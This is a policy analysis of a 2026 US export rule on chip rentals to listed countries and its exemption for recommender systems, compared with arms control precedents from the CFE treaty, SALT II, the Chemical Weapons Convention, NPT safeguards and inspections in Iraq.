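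### Knowledge and later changes of use

US export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer this awareness from a person's conscious disregard of the facts, so a supplier can't protect itself by refusing to ask questions. BIS also requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including whether people in the listed countries indirectly own them.

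A check at the time of sale would soon be out of date, since a data centre can buy chips for local customers and rent them to a Chinese company six months later. In that case the rule requires whoever makes the transfer, such as the data centre's owner or operator, to get a licence. The chips need not move, because US export regulations count a change in an item's use or user within a country as a transfer. According to Morrison Foerster, the duty applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale.

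This clause is useful to drafters of any use-based declaration rule because it puts the duty on whoever controls the chips when the use changes, rather than on the exporter who sold them. A treaty could similarly require a new declaration within days of a change. But somebody has to notice the change, and a data centre may notice a new customer much sooner than a new job from an existing customer.

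Data centres that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". That could be a serious threat to an operator that needs new chips every year, but less serious for one that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster think some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements are open to challenge.

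### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS's summary of the rule describes the exempt systems as commercial recommender systems "such as those used by online retailers or social media companies". EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) adds that the customer must use the computing power exclusively for such systems and that the exemption comes with reporting requirements.

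The government's reason is that these functions "do not pose the same national security threat". That is plausible when they are compared with a model that can help design weapons or break into computer networks, two of the dangers BIS cites as grounds for the rule. But recommenders can raise other security concerns. In 2024 Congress passed a law to force the sale of TikTok, partly for fear that China could influence what the app showed Americans. A larger problem is that the government's reason applies only to the software, which the customer can change while keeping the licensed chips.

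The word "commercial" and the two examples leave hard cases. To recommend posts, a social media company might train a large language model that reads them and decides who should see them, but the finished model might also be able to write computer code. An exemption based on purpose would cover the training, while one based on the type of model would not. A retailer's shopping assistant raises the same question because it recommends products through conversation. Drafters could avoid some of these disputes by exempting only models that can do nothing but rank existing items, although a company could still train a more general model first and cut it down later.

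### Who has to show that it applies

American courts generally expect whoever claims an exception to prove that it applies. For this exemption, that would usually be the chip supplier or the data centre, and neither necessarily knows what the customer is running.

The "knowledge" standard partly reverses this burden. If a customer lied convincingly, the supplier could say it had no reason to expect any use other than recommendations, and BIS would probably have to prove otherwise. The customer knows the truth, but may be in China, where American officials have little power to demand its records. A supplier's contract may deter false claims more than the threat of a fine does, if it lets the supplier cut off the customer's chips.

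The exemption also changes when officials see the evidence. A licence applicant has to persuade BIS before the transaction, but an exempt supplier needs no licence, so BIS has to rely on the reports. These reports are a kind of use-based declaration, but they come from people who claim an unregulated use, whereas a use-based declaration rule would collect declarations from people doing regulated work.

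The rule separately requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely than usual to divert them. BIS's summary applies the recommender exemption only to the requirement for data centres that serve Chinese and other listed customers, so a Malaysian company building a data centre for a Chinese video app's recommender would apparently still need a licence to import the chips. An American cloud company could avoid the import licence too, because companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, as Stan explains in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). If its data centre served only the app's recommender, BIS might receive reports about the site but no licence application.

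### Whether the same chips could train language models

The rule covers chips by their technical classification, and an H100 that ranks videos is identical to one that trains a language model. Recommenders are usually neural networks too. Many keep a huge table with a row of numbers for each user and each item. When a user opens the app, the chips fetch the relevant rows and score items the user might want to see. The company regularly retrains the system on recent clicks, so its chips do both inference and training.

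How easily a cluster could switch depends on how its owner built it. One designed to train large recommenders has fast connections between its chips, which language-model training also needs. One that only serves recommendations may have slower connections, which would make it less suitable for a large training run. Switching might require only different software and data. DeepSeek has moved servers between inference and training daily, which suggests that switching could be routine.

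BIS's summary mentions no upper limit on exempt computing power. Suppose a Chinese video company rents 20,000 H100s for its recommender. Using the whole cluster to train a language model for 55 minutes a day would provide as much computing as running 758 H100s all day. The exemption could therefore undo the effect of the threshold.

Power readings that separate training from inference wouldn't settle the matter, since the recommender trains as well. Four other kinds of evidence might reveal a switch:

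- **Memory use.** Chips running an older kind of recommender spend much of their time fetching rows from tables, while language-model training consists mostly of large multiplications. Some newer recommenders use the transformer, the design behind most language models, which makes the two harder to tell apart.
- **Demand.** A data centre could compare the number of chips with the number of people using the app. If computing power tripled while the audience stayed the same, the customer would have something to explain. It could truthfully or falsely answer that it had adopted a bigger recommender.
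- **Repeated jobs.** An inspector who re-ran a sample of the work would find click records in one case and large amounts of general text in the other. This is probably the best test, but a social media company would be reluctant to let a foreign operator handle its users' data.
- **A new model.** The company might release a language model that its other known chips could not have trained. By then the training would be over.

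The operator is in the best position to collect most of this evidence, but it also earns money from the customer. Unless the reporting rules require measurements, the operator has little reason to look closely at a customer who pays on time.

### Reactions and the first weeks

Most published reactions concern the whole rule rather than the exemption. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the rule "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry warned of unspecified countermeasures. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026), Singapore's government began consulting affected companies about the likely impact on their business. The government also said it did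 not condone using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws.

American officials disagreed among themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official at the Council on Foreign Relations, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the department of blocking action on Megaspeed for months.

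BIS issued the 132-page rule without first asking for comments, as Johnson reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Companies have until 19 January 2027 to respond, and BIS could still revise the exemption.

By 5 December the rule had been in force for 16 days, and existing services had more than ten weeks left to obtain licences. It is too early to judge how many suppliers will claim the exemption or whether customers will abuse it. There is a risk that a recommender cluster will train language models, because the text and the hardware allow it, but no case is known under this rule. It is also too early to say whether the rule has stopped anyone. If Chinese rentals fall this winter, the rule may be working, or customers may have moved to smaller, unlinked sites.

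### Two ways to rewrite the clause

Supporters of a capability-based rule would delete the exemption. The clause might then read: "A licence is required to supply more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from the listed countries, whatever they run on it." Video companies could still get their chips, because BIS could approve their applications and attach conditions, such as meters on the power supply, but they would have to justify their applications before the chips arrived. BIS would have to review more applications, and the rule would also burden retailers that only wanted the chips to sell shoes.

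The capability-based version would be much less burdensome as a declaration rule. The data centre would report the chips, their location and the customer, and nobody would need permission.

Someone drafting a use-based rule would replace the capacity threshold with the dangerous activity: "A licence is required before a company from the listed countries uses rented chips to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations." 758 H100s could perform about that many operations in a year. Recommenders would need no exemption unless the recommending model was general-purpose. However, BIS also wants to control who runs advanced models, so the drafter would have to add running them as a second activity and decide when a language model that recommends products counts as advanced.

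The three versions would treat the company with 20,000 H100s differently:

| Rule | While the chips only recommend videos | If they start training a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule | No data-centre licence, but reporting | The exemption no longer applies |
| Capability-based declaration | The data centre declares all 20,000 chips | No new declaration |
| Use-based declaration | Nobody declares anything | The company declares the training |

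None of these rules would automatically alert the government to a secret switch, but the capability-based declaration would at least give it an address and a number of chips to check. The November rule could provide nearly the same information if exempt users had to report both, so the content of their reports may matter more than whether the exemption survives. BIS could keep exempting these users from the licence and still require all of them to declare their clusters.

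## How arms control treaties have handled claims of purpose

Governments argued about the purpose of equipment long before anyone proposed a treaty on AI chips. Cold War negotiators had to decide whether a tank counted if it belonged to the navy, and how many warheads to assume a closed silo held. Chemical and nuclear inspectors deal with materials that civilian industry also uses. Gaps in the records helped persuade governments that Iraq still had weapons it had destroyed years earlier.

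### Soviet tanks in naval units

The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1990) limited how many tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and attack helicopters its 22 signatories could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. Its counting rule resembles a capability-based declaration rule because it counts everything that fits the definitions, apart from seven exceptions, including museum pieces, equipment used only for research, and some vehicles of internal security forces. A state that reports unusually many exempt items in more than two successive annual exchanges must explain them if another party asks.

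None of the exceptions mentions naval forces. Yet when the signatories exchanged figures in November 1990, the Soviet Union left out more than 6,000 items, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, a US legal analysis of the dispute. The Soviet high command had transferred three divisions to the naval infantry and equipped a new coastal defence force, according to a history from the same organisation. Soviet diplomats argued that these forces' tanks did not count because the treaty did not cover naval units.

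In February 1991 the Soviet Union gave way on some of the items but still left out almost 5,500. Nearly all of them belonged to three forces:

| Soviet force | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |

The other 21 signatories rejected the Soviet argument. US Secretary of State James Baker announced that President Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate for ratification. In March, Baker told the Soviet foreign minister, "Twenty-two countries have signed this treaty, and only one has changed the rules." The breakthrough came in late May, according to the Federation of American Scientists history, when the chief of the Soviet general staff brought new proposals to Washington.

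The two sides settled the dispute at a conference in Vienna on 14 June 1991. In the Soviet government's *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), it accepted these legally binding terms:

- The three forces would not exceed the holdings in the table.
- The Soviet Union would cut a further 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces, the same numbers that the coastal and naval forces held.
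- Other parties could demand inspections of the coastal and naval units.
- The rocket forces' vehicles would stay outside the treaty's limits as internal security equipment, but they all had to be armoured personnel carriers.

Neither government gave up its interpretation of the treaty. A British minister told Parliament that the Soviet Union would comply with the limits "in practice" (Hansard, 1991). The statement also tried to prevent similar arguments in future by counting all land-based equipment of the listed kinds "irrespective of assignment", unless the statement, the treaty or a related declaration specifically exempted it. Bush sent the treaty to the Senate on 9 July.

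The Soviet argument was much like a claim that 8,000 chips need not be declared because they model the weather. The Soviet Union had changed only the name of the unit that held the tanks. Drafters of a capability-based rule could borrow the phrase "irrespective of assignment" almost unchanged. They could also require parties to exchange figures at signing, as the treaty's parties did, which revealed the dispute while the United States could still refuse to ratify.

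However, tanks have no civilian users, so counting the naval infantry's tanks did not burden factories or hospitals. The same clause in a compute treaty would cover every weather centre and video company above the threshold. As part of the settlement, the Soviet Union also agreed to modify 753 armoured vehicles by removing the seats from one side and welding in ammunition racks, so that they could no longer carry a full squad. Nobody has a similarly simple way to stop an H100 from training neural networks while leaving it able to run weather models.

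US officials had earlier thought that 20,000 to 40,000 items were missing from the Soviet figures, but the explanation was mostly lawful. The Soviet Union had moved thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits didn't apply. Together with exports and destruction, this had roughly halved its tanks in the treaty area, from 41,580 in July 1988 to 20,694. By January 1991, US intelligence estimated the discrepancy at 2,000 to 3,000 items. A compute treaty that covered only some countries would leave a worse gap, because chips in a country outside the treaty can train a model for an owner anywhere, while tanks east of the Urals are far from the front.

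### Missiles counted by type

Some long-range missiles carry several warheads that can hit separate targets. In November 1974 the American and Soviet leaders agreed to limit each side to 1,320 such systems, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021). But a satellite photograph of a closed silo doesn't show how many warheads are inside.

SALT II, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), counted launchers by type. If either side had developed and tested a type of launcher for missiles with multiple warheads, every launcher of that type counted as a multiple-warhead launcher, except those for testing and training. A state could not reduce its total by saying that a particular silo held a missile with one warhead.

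The Soviet Union wanted special treatment for two missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. The 1976 US *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* reported that the fields had 180 launchers of a type associated with a multiple-warhead missile. American intelligence indicated that some of the launchers held an older missile without multiple independent warheads, but had no hard evidence of how many. Soviet negotiators said more than half held the older missile.

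The final text counted every launcher in both fields. The Soviet claim may well have been true, but the Americans could not check it. If it was true, at least 91 launchers took up about 7 per cent of the 1,320 limit without carrying the weapons the limit was meant to restrict.

For bombers, the treaty allowed a claim of purpose if the aircraft's design supported it. An aircraft of a heavy bomber type escaped the count only if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The other side had to be able to verify these features with its own satellites and similar means. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft as tankers, but that use alone did not exempt them, and it agreed to give them such differences within six months of the treaty taking effect.

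The negotiators made exceptions. They agreed that the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft closely related to a Soviet bomber, was a separate type in its existing configuration. They did not count the Backfire bomber, another disputed aircraft, after the Soviet Union promised in writing not to give it intercontinental range and confirmed that it would build no more than 30 a year. These assurances were partly about purpose, but American intelligence could monitor the production rate.

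Neither country ratified SALT II, although both observed its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The deadline for altering the tankers therefore never became legally binding. Still, the two rivals agreed in the type rule to overcount some weapons to avoid arguing about each one.

Counting by type would suit chips quite well. An inspector who can't tell which job an H100 is running could treat every H100 as capable of training, because other H100s have trained large models. Overcounting chips would also do less harm than overcounting missile silos did, because a miscounted silo used up part of a fixed quota. A weather centre that declares its chips would only have to file a form, unless the treaty also capped the number of chips.

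Rules based on observable differences are much harder to apply to AI chips. An H100 looks the same whether it forecasts rain or trains a language model, so any visible difference has to come from the data center around it. Slow connections between groups of chips are the closest equivalent to the visible differences between a tanker and a bomber, but an operator could replace cables far more easily than an air force could rebuild a tanker as a bomber. Rivals could also watch missile tests to learn when a type had first carried multiple warheads, but they can't watch the first large training run on a new chip, so a treaty would have to classify chips by their specifications.

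### A ban based on purpose and declarations based on quantity

Negotiators on chemical weapons faced a problem closer to that of AI chips, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol is used in some inks and can also be made into mustard gas. Triethanolamine is found in shampoo and can be used to make a related weapon.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemicals according to their purpose. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that all toxic chemicals and their ingredients count as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, protection against chemical attack, and law enforcement. The types and quantities must also fit the purpose. A state can't hold nerve gas to capture escaped prisoners, and a company with a small ink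 factory couldn't justify holding a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines its ban by purpose so that it covers weapons nobody had invented when it was drafted. But industrial declarations depend on lists of chemicals and quantities, not on a company's intentions. *Controlled Chemicals* describes these lists and is published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the convention. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few peaceful uses, and each state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with wider commercial uses. Large producers of many unlisted organic chemicals must also make declarations.

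| Chemicals | Declare above (per year) | Open to routine inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, depending on the chemical | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

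India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention notes that the inspection thresholds are generally ten times the declaration thresholds. Many companies therefore have to file a form but don't face routine inspections. Companies have declared thousands of sites under the rules for unlisted chemicals alone, which is some evidence that a broad civilian register can work.

The convention's parties have argued about what a permitted purpose allows. In October 2002, Russian special forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by releasing an aerosol of chemicals that act on the central nervous system. They freed hostages, but 125 people died from the chemicals (Quinn 2022, *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*). Law enforcement was a permitted purpose, but the convention didn't specify whether that included using such chemicals.

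The parties answered 19 years later, in December 2021, when they decided by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions, that such aerosols were inconsistent with law enforcement. Russia and China voted against. The decision, OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), relies on scientific advice that the chemicals spread unevenly and affect people differently, so a dose that quickly subdues one person may kill another. The parties could therefore settle the question without deciding what the Russian forces had intended. But they did not rule on other permitted purposes, and the Red Cross wanted the decision to cover other ways of delivering the chemicals too.

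A compute treaty could copy the convention's structure by banning certain training runs while basing declarations on the number of chips. It could also require inspections only above a higher threshold, although runs split among small sites would then be harder to catch. The test of types and quantities would help identify implausible claims. For example, if similar weather services manage with 500 H100s, a service with 8,000 should have to explain what the rest are for.

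The Chemical Weapons Convention can sort chemicals by danger because industry has little use for those like sarin. A list of chips can't separate harmless work from forbidden training in this way. Inspectors can also test a sample from a pipe for traces of a nerve agent, whereas a chip keeps no trace of a finished training job. The convention is therefore a precedent for declaring chips by quantity, but it gives less reason to expect that inspectors could establish what those chips had done.

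### Nuclear material and the submarine exception

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts this material into bombs. A state must account even for uranium meant for a power station or a research laboratory, although small quantities and early stages of production such as mining get lighter treatment.

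One important exception depends on purpose. The treaty bans nuclear explosives but not every military use, so a state may fuel a submarine's reactor. Mayhew (2023), in *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards*, explains that paragraph 14 of the model safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for such a use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (2017) confirms that the drafters had submarines in mind.

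Before a state removes nuclear fuel from safeguards for a military use, it must tell the IAEA what the activity is, show that it hasn't promised to use the material only for peaceful purposes, and agree not to put the material in a weapon. It must also report the quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material. Safeguards apply again when the material returns to peaceful use. The exception limits what inspectors can verify, but they still know how much material is outside safeguards.

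The drafters disagreed about who should approve these arrangements. The IAEA's director general proposed requiring approval from its Board of Governors. Several states objected that the use was lawful and that no country should be able to block it out of dislike for submarines. They won, and the text requires the agency to agree as promptly as possible. According to Mayhew, the director general may consult the board but doesn't have to.

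No state had used paragraph 14 by 2023, so how it would work in practice was untested. That question has become urgent because Australia plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines through AUKUS, its partnership with Britain and the United States. An IAEA circular records the objection that weapon-grade uranium would go to a country without nuclear weapons and be outside safeguards. The plan was still on the board's agenda in September 2026, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026).

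That month South Korea also asked to begin talks on submarine fuel (The Korea Times, *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement*, 2026). China objected at a board meeting in November, and the United States replied that the IAEA had the authority to negotiate (Alaska Native News, *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*, 2026). States still disagree about how to apply the exception more than half a century after the drafters wrote it.

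The part of the nuclear model best suited to AI is the general account of material. Under a similar rule for chips, a state that wanted to keep inspectors out of a secret military cluster would still have to declare how many chips were there. Other parties would dislike the secrecy, but they could estimate the largest model the cluster might train.

Copying the submarine exception itself would be riskier. To make a weapon from submarine fuel, a state would have to remove the fuel from the reactor and process it, and could not easily put it back. A military cluster could train a forbidden model at night and return to its permitted work in the morning without anyone moving a chip. The US exemption for recommender systems has the same weakness, since allowing equipment for one purpose does not prevent its use for another.

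The non-proliferation treaty also treats states unequally. Its five recognised nuclear powers don't have to put all their civilian material under safeguards, whereas an AI treaty would have little value unless it bound the United States and China. Few businesses handle enriched uranium, but factories make AI chips by the million and companies use them almost everywhere. Inspectors could count chips, but they could hardly give each cluster the attention that the IAEA gives a uranium enrichment plant.

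### Iraq's missing records

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles and to destroy them under international supervision. That summer Iraq secretly destroyed many of them, along with much of the evidence that it no longer had them.

At first, the gaps in Iraq's accounts were evidence of a real weapons programme. Iraq had imported large amounts of growth media, the nutrients laboratories use to grow bacteria, and said its hospitals needed them for diagnostic tests. By 1995 UN inspectors could not account for about 17 tonnes, far more than the hospitals could have used. The inspectors suspected a biological weapons programme, and later that year Iraq admitted to having had one.

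The same kind of reasoning failed in 2003. On 27 January Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Security Council about an Iraqi air force document showing that Iraq had dropped 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988. Iraq had declared using 19,500. That left 6,500 bombs unaccounted for, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. In February Blix warned the council not to conclude that weapons existed just because they were unaccounted for, though he did not rule out that they did.

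The American and British governments were much more confident that Iraq was hiding weapons, and they invaded in March. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for them, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Searchers and soldiers did find old munitions from before the Gulf War.

The mistake had other causes besides missing records. Iraq had lied to inspectors and obstructed their work for years, and Western intelligence agencies had believed false informants. But the records would have been a poor guide even if Iraq had cooperated fully in 2003, because an army fighting a long war could easily lose track of thousands of bombs. A gap in the records was likely whether or not Iraq had kept any bombs.

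Foreign suppliers had their own records of how much bacterial growth media Iraq had bought, and the amount was too large for the hospital use Iraq claimed. Factory records would give inspectors a similar check on a count of AI chips. Unexplained chip-hours are weaker grounds for suspicion than the growth media were, because no supplier has a separate record of them.

A state can also show inspectors a missing chip, or what remains of it. Iraq destroyed bombs in 1991, then dug them up in early 2003 so that inspectors could count them. The certificates of destruction in the MIRI draft treaty would avoid some of this trouble for broken chips. But a state that has to account for six weeks of computing has no physical remains to show inspectors.

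Inspectors elsewhere have responded more calmly to missing material. In January 2003 Japan acknowledged that about 206 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for after 25 years of operation at its Tokai plant, which separated plutonium from used nuclear fuel. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so the missing amount was enough for about 25. Governments did not conclude that Japan had built weapons. The plant had been under safeguards throughout, and engineers could attribute much of the difference to measurement errors and plutonium lost in waste.

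The comparison suggests that the same gap should count for less where inspectors have had regular access and the operator has an explanation they can test. For AI clusters, this supports treating undocumented compute as grounds for an inquiry, but not as proof of a breach. It also favours steps that reduce future doubt, such as metering the power supply, over punishment for past activity that inspectors can't reconstruct.

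An error like the one over Iraq could be harder to correct if it concerned the use of AI chips. The Iraq Survey Group had access to the whole country and was looking for objects as large as bombs and factories. A forbidden model is a set of files that might fit on a few disks, and its owner could copy it abroad in hours. If a government wrongly accused a rival of training one, even a search as extensive as the one in Iraq might not prove that the model had never existed.
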